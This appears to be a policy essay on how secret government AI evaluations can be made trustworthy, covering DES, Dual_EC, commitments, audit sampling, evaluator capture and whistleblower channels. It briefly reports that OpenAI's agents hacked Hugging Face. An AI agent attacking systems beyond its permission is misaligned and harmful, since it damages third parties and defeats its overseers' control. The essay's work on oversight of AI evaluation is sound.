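The older cipher was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which IBM designed and the government adopted in 1977. The government published the whole cipher but not the reasons for its design. Critics suspected a trapdoor here too, and their suspicion centered on the S-boxes, eight tables that DES uses to scramble data. IBM would not fully explain how it had chosen them, because the NSA had asked it to keep some of the test findings secret.

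The explanation came 17 years later, in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994). Coppersmith, who had helped design the cipher at IBM, revealed that by 1974 the team knew of an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks for patterns in how the results differ, which can reveal the key. IBM had chosen the S-boxes to weaken those patterns. After talking to the NSA, it kept its reasons secret because they would have revealed an attack that worked against many other ciphers. Academic researchers published the technique around 1990. Even then, using it on DES required about 160 trillion chosen messages.

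The evidence is mixed on whether the NSA secretly strengthened the cipher, as people often say it did. Coppersmith credits IBM's team and mentions only technical advice from the NSA. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) concluded that the NSA had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes and had not tampered with the design. But in Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011), the NSA's Dickie George acknowledged that the agency had changed the S-boxes, though he said it had not added a trapdoor. All three accounts reject the trapdoor, and decades of public analysis support that conclusion.

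The cipher's real weakness was its key length, which was public. The NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key would be enough, but critics argued from the start that 56 bits was too few. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says that in July 1998 it built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. The critics were right about the key length, whose strength they could calculate, though they had been wrong about the part of the cipher they could not inspect.

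### The Dual_EC random-number generator

Encryption also needs random numbers, because anyone who can predict them can work out the keys. In 2006 NIST published a standard that included a generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had supplied. The generator relies on two fixed constants. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers pointed out that whoever chose the constants could hold a secret number that would let them predict the generator's output. NIST had published the constants but could not show that the NSA had chosen them innocently.

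In 2013, press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the weakness was deliberate. NIST then told people to stop using the generator and reopened the standard for public comment, but did not remove the generator until 2015. Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, concedes in *NIST VCAT Report and Dual EC DRBG* (2014) that there were many reasons to reject or modify the generator. Nobody has published the secret number, so the evidence of an intentional backdoor is strong but circumstantial.

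NIST asked its outside advisers to investigate, and they reported in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, 2014). The experts found that NIST had ignored the warnings because it had too few specialists of its own and trusted the NSA too much, according to *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* (Computerworld, 2014). The committee recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers and be able to assess the NSA's advice and "reject it when warranted" (quoted in Laurie, *VCAT report on NIST's process review*, 2014).

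This history matters for AI because the government's AI testing center belongs to NIST and also relies on the NSA and other agencies for classified expertise. If the NSA gave the center a secret hacking test, the center would need staff who could tell whether the test was good.

DES and Dual_EC show why a good record isn't enough. Both standards contained unexplained numbers that the NSA had influenced or supplied. These numbers gave DES a hidden strength and probably gave Dual_EC a hidden weakness, but the two looked much the same to an outsider. Dual_EC also shows that publication only helps if someone has the power and the will to act on what readers find.

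### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, each made a virus based on H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, urged the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the work.

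The board reversed itself at the end of March 2012, after reading revised papers and hearing new evidence. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. Fouchier had clarified that the ferrets infected through the air did not die, and the board heard that the findings could help health officials watch for dangerous mutations in the wild. Officials had also failed to find a workable way to share the missing details only with scientists who needed them. Both papers appeared in full within three months.

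The reversal shows how quickly a judgment about secrecy can change when experts look again, and why an agency should set a date for doing so. It doesn't prove that the first recommendation was wrong, because the board was judging different manuscripts with more information. The absence of a known attack since then doesn't prove that publishing was safe, either. The case also differs from the encryption disputes because the board was deciding what the public could read, not vouching for a secret result. Outsiders did learn from the published vote that a third of the board still objected to the riskier paper, which a bare announcement would have hidden.

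### Publishing the design and keeping the items private

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, propose keeping a test's content private and publishing its design. The content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for deciding whether an answer is correct, and the formula that turns the marks into a score. The design is an account of what the test is supposed to measure, with evidence that it does.

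For the toy-safe test, the evaluators would publish what kinds of safe it covers, how they chose the fifty tasks, what tools the model had and how many attempts it could make. They would also report how often two locksmiths agreed on a grade, and whether models with higher scores helped beginners open more safes. A reader who learned that the model had only one attempt at each task would know, without seeing the tasks, that the score probably understated its ability.

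There are strong reasons to keep test questions private. Truong and colleagues cite an informal test in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older programming problems and none of ten recent ones, which suggests that it had memorized the older ones. Secrecy is also harder to maintain with AI models than with students, because evaluators who test a model over the internet send every question to the developer's computers, where the developer could keep a copy. Evaluators can avoid this problem by running the model on their own machines or by replacing the questions regularly.

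The evidence that a public design creates trust is thinner, because it comes mainly from case studies. One is the SAT, the American college entrance exam, whose owner keeps live questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. Another is NIST's long-running test of face recognition software. NIST keeps the test photographs private but publishes its protocols, each product's error rates and analyses of demographic bias. Truong and colleagues rate trust in this test as high, but that is their own judgment, not a survey result, and NIST's reputation for neutrality may explain the trust just as well as the published protocols do. Still, it is encouraging that NIST, which houses the government's AI testing center, already runs a test this way.

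The division needs two changes for dangerous capabilities. Truong and colleagues count the scoring rule as private content, but outsiders cannot interpret a score of 62% without knowing roughly what counts as a correct answer. Evaluators could publish the general rule and keep the detailed rubric secret. In other cases the design itself may be sensitive, because a list of the exact skills officials fear most could point an attacker toward them. Evaluators would then have to publish a broader description. Neither exception covers procedures such as review deadlines and appeals, which the White House is withholding with its framework.

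### Publishing counts, outcomes and confidence levels

De Mooy proposes reporting yearly how many models the government reviewed and how the reviews ended. An agency could also report how many developers changed something as a result and how often its reviewers disagreed. These figures would let outsiders notice if the agency has never found a problem, or if its number of tests suddenly falls. Annual totals are safer than quarterly ones, because if the agency tested only one model in a quarter and reported a dangerous result, outsiders could tell which model it was.

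Each finding should also come with a confidence level. American intelligence agencies already do this in public, as in their 2021 summary of their views on the origin of COVID-19. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council leaned toward natural exposure to an infected animal with low confidence, and one agency leaned toward a laboratory accident with moderate confidence. The summary revealed little of the underlying intelligence, but readers could see that the question was still open.

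It would be better for evaluators to state their confidence in numbers than in words, because outsiders could check the numbers against events. If an evaluator is 90% confident that each of 20 models is safe, it should turn out to be wrong about roughly two of them. If users later get dangerous help from seven, the evaluator was overconfident, and people should discount its next finding. This check works only for models that reach the public, and some failures will never come to light.

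### Giving full reports to Congress, inspectors general and auditors

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's study of the Data Encryption Standard (DES) shows how legislators can read a secret file on the public's behalf. In late 1977 its staff began interviewing scientists and officials from the NSA, IBM and elsewhere, and analyzed more than 200 pages of documents. By April 1978 the committee had published a short summary of its classified study. The committee cleared the NSA of building a trapdoor into DES, 16 years before Coppersmith explained the cipher's design.

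The committee was largely right, but its summary did not end the argument. The phrase "indirectly assisted" could mean almost anything, and the committee gave no evidence that would have let a cryptographer judge the S-boxes. It also admitted that it could not settle the scientific dispute over how long the cipher would take to break, and reported instead that most of the scientists it consulted thought DES would be secure enough for at least five to ten years. A committee reading an AI evaluation would face the same difficulty, because its members could more easily judge whether officials followed their own rules than whether the tests were any good.

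Full reports should therefore go to people with different skills:

| Reader | What it can check well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Whether officials obeyed the law and told the truth in public | Little technical staff, and members may divide by party |
| An agency's inspector general | Whether staff followed procedures, altered findings or ignored complaints | The President can dismiss an inspector general |
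| The Government Accountability Office | Whether the whole program works, across several agencies | Limited access to intelligence work |

All three have gaps in their access. The Defense Secretary can stop an audit by the department's inspector general on national security grounds, though the inspector general must then notify Congress within 30 days. Under a 2011 intelligence directive, agencies are to cooperate with the Government Accountability Office, but its auditors generally cannot see core intelligence work. The NSA might argue that its hacking benchmark is core intelligence work. Congress could rule out that argument by writing the auditors' access to AI evaluations into law.

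At a minimum, these readers also need to be able to publish a signed statement of which files they read, what they were refused and whether they agree with the agency's published summary. If senior members of both parties sign the same statement, outsiders have more reason to believe it, because at least one party usually stands to gain from embarrassing the administration.

### Setting a date for release

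A release date gives evaluators a reason to be careful, since other experts will eventually read their work. The government took five years to declassify the Skipjack cipher, and IBM's reasons for the design of DES stayed secret for 17. AI models become obsolete much faster than ciphers do, so the normal ten-year limit on classification is too long for most scores. After ten years, nobody will be using the model, and the evaluators may have moved on.

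The executive order on classification lets officials tie declassification to an event instead of a date. They could release the score, the method and any known errors when the developer retires the model or two years after the test, whichever comes first. They could release the questions when they stop using them. Graded transcripts about weapons should stay secret for much longer, because the instructions in them can still cause harm after the model is retired.

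Late release gives the agency a track record, though it cannot help a company deciding today whether to buy the model. If ten old evaluations turn out to be careful and accurate, people have some reason to believe the eleventh, provided that the agency releases all the old ones and not just the best.

### Proving that a report has not changed

The public also needs to know that a report released in two years is the one the evaluators originally wrote. A cryptographic commitment can prove this. It uses a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can work backward from the fingerprint to the file. NIST's standard SHA-256 produces a 256-bit fingerprint, usually written as 64 letters and digits.

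1. The evaluators finish the report and save it as a file that they will not edit again.
2. A computer generates a long random number, called a salt.
3. The evaluators add the salt to the report and run both through the hash function: fingerprint = SHA-256(salt + report).
4. They publish the fingerprint somewhere they cannot alter later, such as the *Federal Register* and several newspapers.
5. They store the report and the salt securely.
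6. When secrecy ends, they release both. Anyone can run step 3 again and compare the result with the published fingerprint.

The salt prevents guessing. Suppose the secret file contained only a score out of 50. Without a salt, anyone could hash all 51 possible scores and see which one matched. With a random 256-bit salt, there are far too many combinations to try.

If the fingerprints match, the text has not changed since the evaluators published the first fingerprint. To cheat, an agency would have to prepare two different reports with the same fingerprint, which would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts by brute force, far more than any computer could make. The NSA designed SHA-256, but the design is public, and outside cryptographers have been trying to break it for more than twenty years. An agency that expects to wait a decade before releasing the report could also use a second, unrelated hash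 function in case someone breaks the first.

A matching fingerprint proves nothing about the quality of the report, because a careless evaluation with a wrong answer key produces a fingerprint just as valid as a careful one. An agency could also write two reports with opposite conclusions about whether the model is safe, commit to both, and later reveal whichever turned out to be right. To prevent this, it should keep a public, numbered register with one entry for each evaluation, so that outsiders can ask about any entry still unopened after its release date.

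The evaluators should make separate fingerprints, each with its own salt, for the items, the transcripts, the score and the method. They can then reveal and prove the score while the transcripts stay secret. With a single fingerprint for the whole report, nobody could verify the score until the agency released the transcripts too. Fingerprinting doesn't suit a test whose existence is secret, unless the register identifies its entries only by number.

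### Rereading a random sample

A random audit checks whether the reports are any good, which a commitment does not. Suppose an agency completes 40 evaluations in a year, about as many as CAISI had completed in total by May 2026, and five of them are seriously flawed. An inspector with a clearance picks eight at random and rereads them in full.

The inspector draws no flawed evaluation only if all five are among the 32 that stay unread. The chance of that is:

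(32/40) × (31/39) × (30/38) × (29/37) × (28/36) ≈ 0.31

The inspector therefore has about a 69% chance of drawing at least one flawed evaluation while rereading only a fifth of them. If the inspector recognizes only half of the flawed evaluations they reread, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 42%.

| Evaluations reread, out of 40 | Chance of drawing the flawed one, if there is only one | Chance of drawing at least one of five | Chance of finding at least one of five, if the inspector spots half |
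|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 43% | 23% |
| 8 | 20% | 69% | 42% |
| 16 | 40% | 94% | 68% |

An audit of this size is likely to detect widespread carelessness but will probably miss a single bad report. Even if the inspector never misses a flaw and finds none in the eight evaluations checked, five of the 40 could quite possibly be flawed, though 12 or more is unlikely. An agency that wants to be sure about one especially important model should have a second team check it rather than rely on random selection.

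The agency must not influence which reports the inspector checks. It should first publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each of the 40 reports, so that it cannot fix flawed ones after learning which were chosen. The inspector can then choose eight using a public source of random numbers, such as a lottery drawing on a date announced in advance. Afterwards the inspector can publish how many evaluations were flawed, and how seriously, without revealing anything about any particular model.

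### Does computer security's preference for openness apply to AI?

Most computer security experts distrust "security by obscurity", protecting a system mainly by hiding how it works. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captured its full description. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, ask what AI researchers can learn from this tradition. They accept that hiding a design can make an attacker's job harder, but they object that people come to rely on the secrecy and that it keeps away the outsiders who would have found the mistakes.

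Expert reviewers can protect people who wouldn't understand an evaluation's technical details even if they could read them. Few people who type a credit card number into a website know how encryption works, but they are safer because experts can examine the methods and raise an alarm. Similarly, a hospital manager wouldn't need to read an AI evaluation report as long as someone capable, with no reason to stay quiet, could read it and object in public.

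Hall and colleagues support their argument with the history of anonymous data. Companies such as AOL and Netflix released customer records with the names removed, and organizations became more careful after outside researchers showed that they could still identify people. This is good evidence that public attacks can correct false confidence, and it applies directly to developers' claims about their safeguards. However, much of the security field's case for openness rests on experience of this kind, and Hall and colleagues acknowledge that a substantial part of that experience survives only as folklore and institutional memory.

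The analogy is weakest for the tests themselves. A cipher still works when its designers publish everything except the key, but a test stops working if developers can train their models on the questions. Hall and colleagues note the general problem that disclosed metrics are easier to game, and that security has no good equivalent. The closest match to Kerckhoffs' rule is for evaluators to publish the test's design, as they would a cipher, and to keep the questions secret and change them often, as they would a key.

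The algorithms that protect federal systems are public, which supports publishing the designs of AI tests but not live test questions. Taylor (2026), who helped set up the American institute, therefore goes too far in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* when he argues that cryptography settled decades ago whether published tests would show adversaries what to evade. His proposal is more modest and more convincing. He wants the institute to publish a set of evaluations alongside the classified ones, starting with biodefense, child safety and ways to trace AI-generated material. Federal agencies could then require evidence from these public tests before they buy a model, much as NIST's validation program created a market for trustworthy encryption products.

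Security researchers customarily warn a company about a flaw before publishing it. This practice suits many AI findings, including a trick that gets past a chatbot's filters or an error in an evaluator's software, but it does not suit a transcript with correct instructions for making a weapon. Hall and colleagues discuss misuse only briefly, comparing it to the long-running debate over criminals who use encrypted messaging. But publishing the transcript would itself help a criminal hurt people, unlike publishing how encrypted messaging works.

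## How can evaluators be protected from those who fund them?

A published fingerprint proves that nobody has changed a report since the evaluators finished it. But the evaluators may have softened it before then, or skipped the one test that the developer or the White House would dislike. This is capture, which happens when an evaluator shapes what it asks, finds or leaves unsaid to suit the interests of whoever funds it, directs it or gives it access. Capture doesn't require a bribe or even a conversation, because people can usually guess what those they depend on want to hear.

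### Who has leverage over an evaluator

| Party | What it controls | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Access to the model, some evaluators' fees, and well-paid jobs | Stop lending models after a harsh report, or hire the people who might write the next one |
| Sponsoring agency | Assignments, budgets and contract renewals | Never commission a test that might embarrass it |
| Political leaders | Appointments and permission to publish | Replace the director or hold back the report |
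| Security agency | Secret test material and clearances | Judge a model by how useful it is to the agency |

A security agency's interest is the hardest to allow for, because outsiders can't tell which way it would bias the agency. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, relays an Axios report that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April, when the company had limited the model to about 40 organizations because of its hacking ability. The NSA's director also decides which models count as covered. An agency that uses a model to break into foreign networks might exaggerate the danger to keep the model from everyone else, or play the danger down so that the developer can keep improving the model without interruption. The weapons laboratories have a milder version of this conflict, because they are customers for the models they test.

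### Why secrecy makes capture hard to detect

NIST, which houses CAISI, came under pressure from the Commerce Secretary over its test results in 1953, when it was called the National Bureau of Standards. Its chemists had found that AD-X2, a powder sold as a way to revive old car batteries, did not work. The new Secretary, Sinclair Weeks, complained that the bureau had ignored "the play of the market place" and forced its director, Allen Astin, to resign. After scientists protested, Weeks kept Astin on while the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the tests. The academy's committee praised the bureau's work and agreed that AD-X2 had no merit. Astin remained director until 1969. Elio Passaglia tells the story in the bureau's official history, *A Unique Institution* (1999).

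Astin kept his job because other scientists could check his work. AD-X2 was on sale, so any competent chemist could add it to a battery and measure the result. If the tests had been secret, Weeks could have told reporters that they were badly done, and nobody outside the government could have contradicted him.

An AI evaluator is in a weaker position when its report is restricted, because outsiders can't compare the report with what officials say about it, as they could if it were public. When officials announce that a model raised no serious concerns, the announcement reads the same whether the evaluators found nothing, found something and toned it down, or never looked. Outsiders therefore have to look for indirect signs, such as who was appointed, who left and who gives the orders.

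### CAISSI's directors and its reporting line

CAISI lost two directors in 2026. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and replaced him within days. Mitchell reports that a department official thanked Burns and told the Daily Signal that Commerce had decided to go in a different direction. But MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials removed Burns once the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon.

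Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. In November the center still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in.

In an August letter, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, asked Commerce to justify the White House's ousting of both directors. The evidence that the White House forced them out is much stronger for Burns than for Fall, whom Khanna describes earlier in the letter as having resigned. Khanna also cites reports that CAISI had stopped publishing results on whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party propaganda. Under Trump's own AI Action Plan, the center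 was supposed to study this and publish "as appropriate". A staff shortage might explain the reported halt, but fear of helping attackers can't easily explain it, because knowing that a chatbot repeats propaganda doesn't help anyone build a weapon.

The center's lines of authority have changed too. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the science director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center. In November two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally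 to one of its offices.

All of this comes from anonymous sources, and none of them said anyone had altered a finding. But Cairncross is also one of the officials who reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports. An informal arrangement makes his influence harder to trace, because Congress can't easily demand a document that defines it.

### The case for staying close to power

Some people told the Associated Press that moving the center closer to the President could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with Commerce had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions. Even an independent evaluator is useless if its warnings never reach a decision-maker.

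Britain offers some support for this view. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and the institute has more influence across government than CAISI does. The institute also seems to find more vulnerabilities. Transformer notes that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable credit it with finding several and CAISI with none.

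The British institute is also much better funded, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of closeness to political leaders. It does show that people who advise a prime minister can still run a demanding test and publish an embarrassing setup error. The risk to evaluators depends on whether leaders use the relationship mainly to learn about findings or to give testers instructions. At CAISSI, the best-documented result of that relationship so far is the instruction to stop publishing.

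### What a conflict-of-interest audit can find

Gallo reports that the Government Accountability Office reviewed the Defense Department's five study and analysis centers in 2019 and found that all five had conflict-of-interest policies and practices in line with federal rules and the department's guidance.

An audit like this can show that a center has written rules, that staff disclose their investments and that managers act on the disclosures. It would probably catch a center that let an analyst with shares in a company review that company's product. But the federal rules mainly cover a contractor's other business interests, which don't include the sponsor. A center that always tells its sponsor what the sponsor wants to hear could pass easily. The auditors would also miss a project that nobody proposed because everyone knew the sponsor would reject it.

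To look for pressure from sponsors, cleared auditors could pick twenty reports at random and compare the staff's first draft of each with the version the center delivered after the sponsor had commented. If a draft stated that a model gave beginners real help and the final version called the help limited, the center should be able to produce the evidence that justified the change. Some changes will be honest corrections, but that is a poor explanation if nearly all of them favor the sponsor. The auditors could also ask for a list of the projects the sponsor rejected.

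### Evaluators that depend on the companies they test

Nonprofit and commercial evaluators don't depend on a government sponsor, but most need a developer's cooperation. METR has said that it takes no fees from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepts free use of their models. In 2026 METR investigated how OpenAI's agents came to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the inquiry used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. METR used them to run a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack, so the model METR used might have shared some of the other's blind spots.

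Free credits give a developer less leverage than a fee would, because METR can't pay salaries with them. The conditions attached to access may matter more. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR noted that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. Readers could take that into account only because METR disclosed it, and a nondisclosure agreement can easily forbid an evaluator to reveal the agreement's terms.

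The European Union has tried to reduce this leverage. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), the EU's code of practice requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to give external evaluators free access for testing. Developers that sign the code can't present access as a favor, but they can still prefer agreeable evaluators.

The United States is about to try a weaker safeguard, a voluntary AI accord that the White House agreed with six companies in September 2026. On December 3, the White House announced dates for the accord. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX will each hire an external auditor by December 31. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

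Oddly, the companies must hire their auditors a month before they must adopt minimum standards for the controls that the auditors will presumably check. The White House calls these "minimum internal standards", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. If the companies write the standards themselves, an auditor could truthfully report that a company had met them while telling the public very little about whether its models were safe.

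Some auditors want stricter rules for their own profession. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors and calls the gap a giant loophole. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from inside the industry, argues that a credible market would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits, and accreditation rules could keep out its competitors. Still, such undercutting is plausible, because a company that chooses its own auditor can look for a cheaper and more lenient one. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

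### Taking the choice of auditor away from the company

The best evidence on this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each industrial plant had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure its pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator and published the results in 2013. Some plants kept the old system. For the rest, the experimenters assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and had other engineers repeat some of their measurements.

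When plants chose and paid their own pollution auditors, the auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit, when the true figures were often well above it. In an experiment, auditors who were randomly assigned to plants were about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and their plants then cut their emissions. The experiment introduced several changes together, so it can't show that random assignment would work without the repeat measurements. Measuring smoke is also easier than testing an AI model. But the experiment is strong evidence that auditors become much more honest when the companies they audit stop choosing and paying them.

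The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a similar system for AI. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms and decide which firm audits which developer. Developers that opted in would pay fees to support the system. Because the clearinghouse would assign the auditors, a developer could not shop for a lenient one, and a firm that wrote a harsh report about Google would not have to worry about losing Google's business.

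If companies can opt out of the fee, they keep some leverage, because a developer that dislikes its assigned auditors can leave. Developers would also still control access to their models unless Congress required them to provide it. The clearinghouse would be a government body, so an administration could appoint someone who assigned lenient auditors to companies it favored. The federation warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, and gives this as a reason for private auditors to do the testing under government oversight.

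The proposal works better for trade secrets than for state secrets. Accredited firms could read a developer's confidential results under contract, but few of their staff would have the clearances to grade a test that involves nuclear secrets. For classified work, the clearinghouse could choose from a short list of national laboratories and federally funded centers. A short list makes assignment less random and gives each evaluator more reason to worry about its relationship with the agencies.

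California's legislature has approved SB 813, which Stan reports would require a state agency to certify independent organizations to test frontier models by January 2028. Certification can exclude incompetent testers, but it won't make the remaining ones independent if developers can still choose among them.

### Pooled money and compulsory levies

A pooled fund can keep an evaluator's payment from depending on any one company, without creating a new federal agency. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that a separate organization manage the money and that the fund define who qualifies as an independent assessor, including requirements for testing experience and internal security. It cites the AI Safety Fund, which the nonprofit Meridian Institute originally ran. With such a fund, no single donor could punish an evaluator by canceling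 its contract. But if a few large companies supplied most of the money, they could still let the fund shrink after a bad year.

A compulsory levy would be harder for companies to avoid. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposes an enlarged center. If the six companies in the accord split its running costs equally, each would pay roughly $11 million to $26 million a year, a small expense for firms of their size.

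A levy can fail, as one did in US banking. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal regulator, was funded by fees from the savings banks it supervised, and some lenders could switch regulators by changing their legal form. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, switched to the office in 2007. Washington Mutual, which supplied as much as 15% of the office's revenue, collapsed under its supervision in 2008. Congress later abolished the office. An AI levy should therefore be compulsory, and companies should not be able to choose which evaluator it supports. If one developer would supply a large share of the money, Congress should also guarantee the evaluator's budget for several years, so that the evaluator would not have to dismiss staff if it lost that developer.

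Having several sponsors would similarly reduce the government's leverage. Gallo notes that the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Social Security Administration already share one federally funded center. JASON survived the loss of its Pentagon contract partly because it had another customer. An AI center with three sponsors could continue after one withdrew, provided that each could commission tests without the others' consent. Otherwise, each additional sponsor could block the work. Multiple sponsors wouldn't protect the center from a President who disliked it, because all three agencies would answer to the White House.

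### Fixed terms and separate testers

A fixed term gives a director limited protection against being fired for delivering bad news. The commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics serves a four-year term, but in August 2025 Trump fired Erika McEntarfer from that post hours after the bureau published weak employment figures. The Federation of American Scientists is worried by decisions such as *Slaughter*, which concerned the President's power to dismiss a member of an independent commission.

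McEntarfer's case also shows that a fixed term can help reveal the likely reason for a firing even when it doesn't prevent it. The public knew when her term was due to end and which figures had just come out, so the firing immediately looked like a response to them. People still disagree about whether Burns and Fall were pushed out. Congress could give CAISSI's director a five-year term, require the President to send it written reasons for ending the term early, and have a career deputy take over automatically. The President could still remove the director but would find it harder to disguise the reason or install a friendlier replacement the same day.

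Agencies that want to use a model would have less influence over its evaluation if different people set the standard and ran the tests. Congress did something similar for weapons in 1983, when it created a director of operational testing at the Pentagon who is independent of the military services that buy them. The director sends an annual report to Congress and the Defense Secretary at the same time, in classified and unclassified versions. An AI equivalent would let the NSA write secret hacking tasks while someone outside the agency ran the tests and reported the results.

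For decades, the testing office had enough legal independence to criticize expensive weapons, but it did not control its own staffing. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that reduced its staff by about half. A separate tester therefore needs a guaranteed minimum budget as well as a separate boss.

### Limits on moving between evaluators and developers

Federal employees must step aside from matters that affect a company while they are negotiating a job with it. After leaving government, they may never represent the company to the government on a specific matter they worked on. They may still take the job, so a CAISSI tester could finish a report on an OpenAI model, then apply to OpenAI and start work there the following month. The staff of a privately run research center are not federal employees, so any comparable limits have to be written into the center's contract.

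A one-year ban on evaluators joining any company whose model they have tested would weaken the temptation to be lenient. It would also make hiring harder, because AI companies pay much more than the government and many specialists expect to return to them. The government could reduce that problem by paying evaluators for part of the waiting period, as banks and trading firms sometimes do when they stop departing employees from joining a rival.

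Someone who has worked at two leading developers, as Burns has, probably understands their models well but may favor or resent a former employer. The usual remedy is to keep that person out of decisions about the company for a year or two. That works for an ordinary tester, but a director barred from decisions about both OpenAI and Anthropic would miss much of the center's most important work. A deputy would then need clear authority over those cases. The government should apply whatever rule it chooses equally to every developer. Excluding former employees of one company because the President is quarreling with it would make the center less independent.

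### Protected channels for dissent

These rules don't help much if the only people who know about a distorted finding have nowhere to report it. At Livermore in the 1980s, for example, the physicist Edward Teller wrote secret letters to senior officials that greatly overstated progress on the laboratory's X-ray laser, a missile defense project that never produced a working weapon. Roy Woodruff, who ran the weapons program, drafted a correction, but the laboratory's director would not send it. Woodruff gave up his post in 1985, and the public did not learn about the dispute until 1987.

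Today an NSA employee or contractor in Woodruff's position could use the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998:

1. The employee takes an "urgent concern" to the agency's inspector general.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it is credible.
3. If it is, the head of the agency has seven days to forward it to the congressional intelligence committees.
4. If the inspector general rejects the complaint, the employee may go to the committees directly, after telling the agency and following its security instructions.

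A false statement to Congress counts as an urgent concern, so an evaluator could report officials who told a committee that a dangerous model was safe. Differences of opinion about public policy do not count. A complaint that colleagues prompted a model badly could fall between the two.

Officials have also delayed complaints. In 2019 the acting intelligence director held one about Trump for roughly three weeks past the deadline, after Justice Department lawyers advised that it did not qualify. Congress has since left it to inspectors general to decide whether a complaint qualifies. Protection against reprisals is weaker than the reporting procedure, because NSA employees who suffer them must rely mainly on inspectors general and can't sue. CAISI staff are somewhat better protected, since ordinary civil service law covers them and lets them take classified disclosures to an inspector general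 or to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates reprisals.

Auditors hired by companies have less protection. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects some of a developer's safety staff when they report serious dangers, but not an outside auditor's employees. The contracts under the White House accord could partly fill this gap by stating that no nondisclosure agreement prevents an auditor from reporting a suspected danger to a named government office.

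Evaluators shouldn't have to become whistleblowers to raise most technical disagreements. Congress could let any evaluator attach a signed dissent to a restricted report and could forbid managers to remove it, so everyone cleared to read the report would also see the dissent. This would improve on the weapons laboratories' system, in which the director of the criticized laboratory summarizes the critics' findings.

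### A right to announce that a finding exists

Evaluators could also have the right to publish a short notice when someone else withholds their work. For example, CAISSI might announce that it had completed a cyber evaluation of a named model on a certain date and recorded a serious concern, and that the National Cyber Director had withheld the report. The notice would contain no score, task or transcript. Anyone who then described the model as free of concerns would be contradicting a public record.

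A notice can help an attacker by identifying a model worth trying. The evaluator could delay the notice until the developer had added safeguards or 90 days had passed, whichever came first. In biology and chemistry, it could leave out the subject of the concern. If the test's existence is legitimately secret, the notice would have to go to congressional committees instead of the public.

Evaluators would also have to issue a notice for every withheld evaluation, including those that found nothing worrying. Otherwise developers would press them to issue notices selectively, and readers would treat each notice as an accusation.

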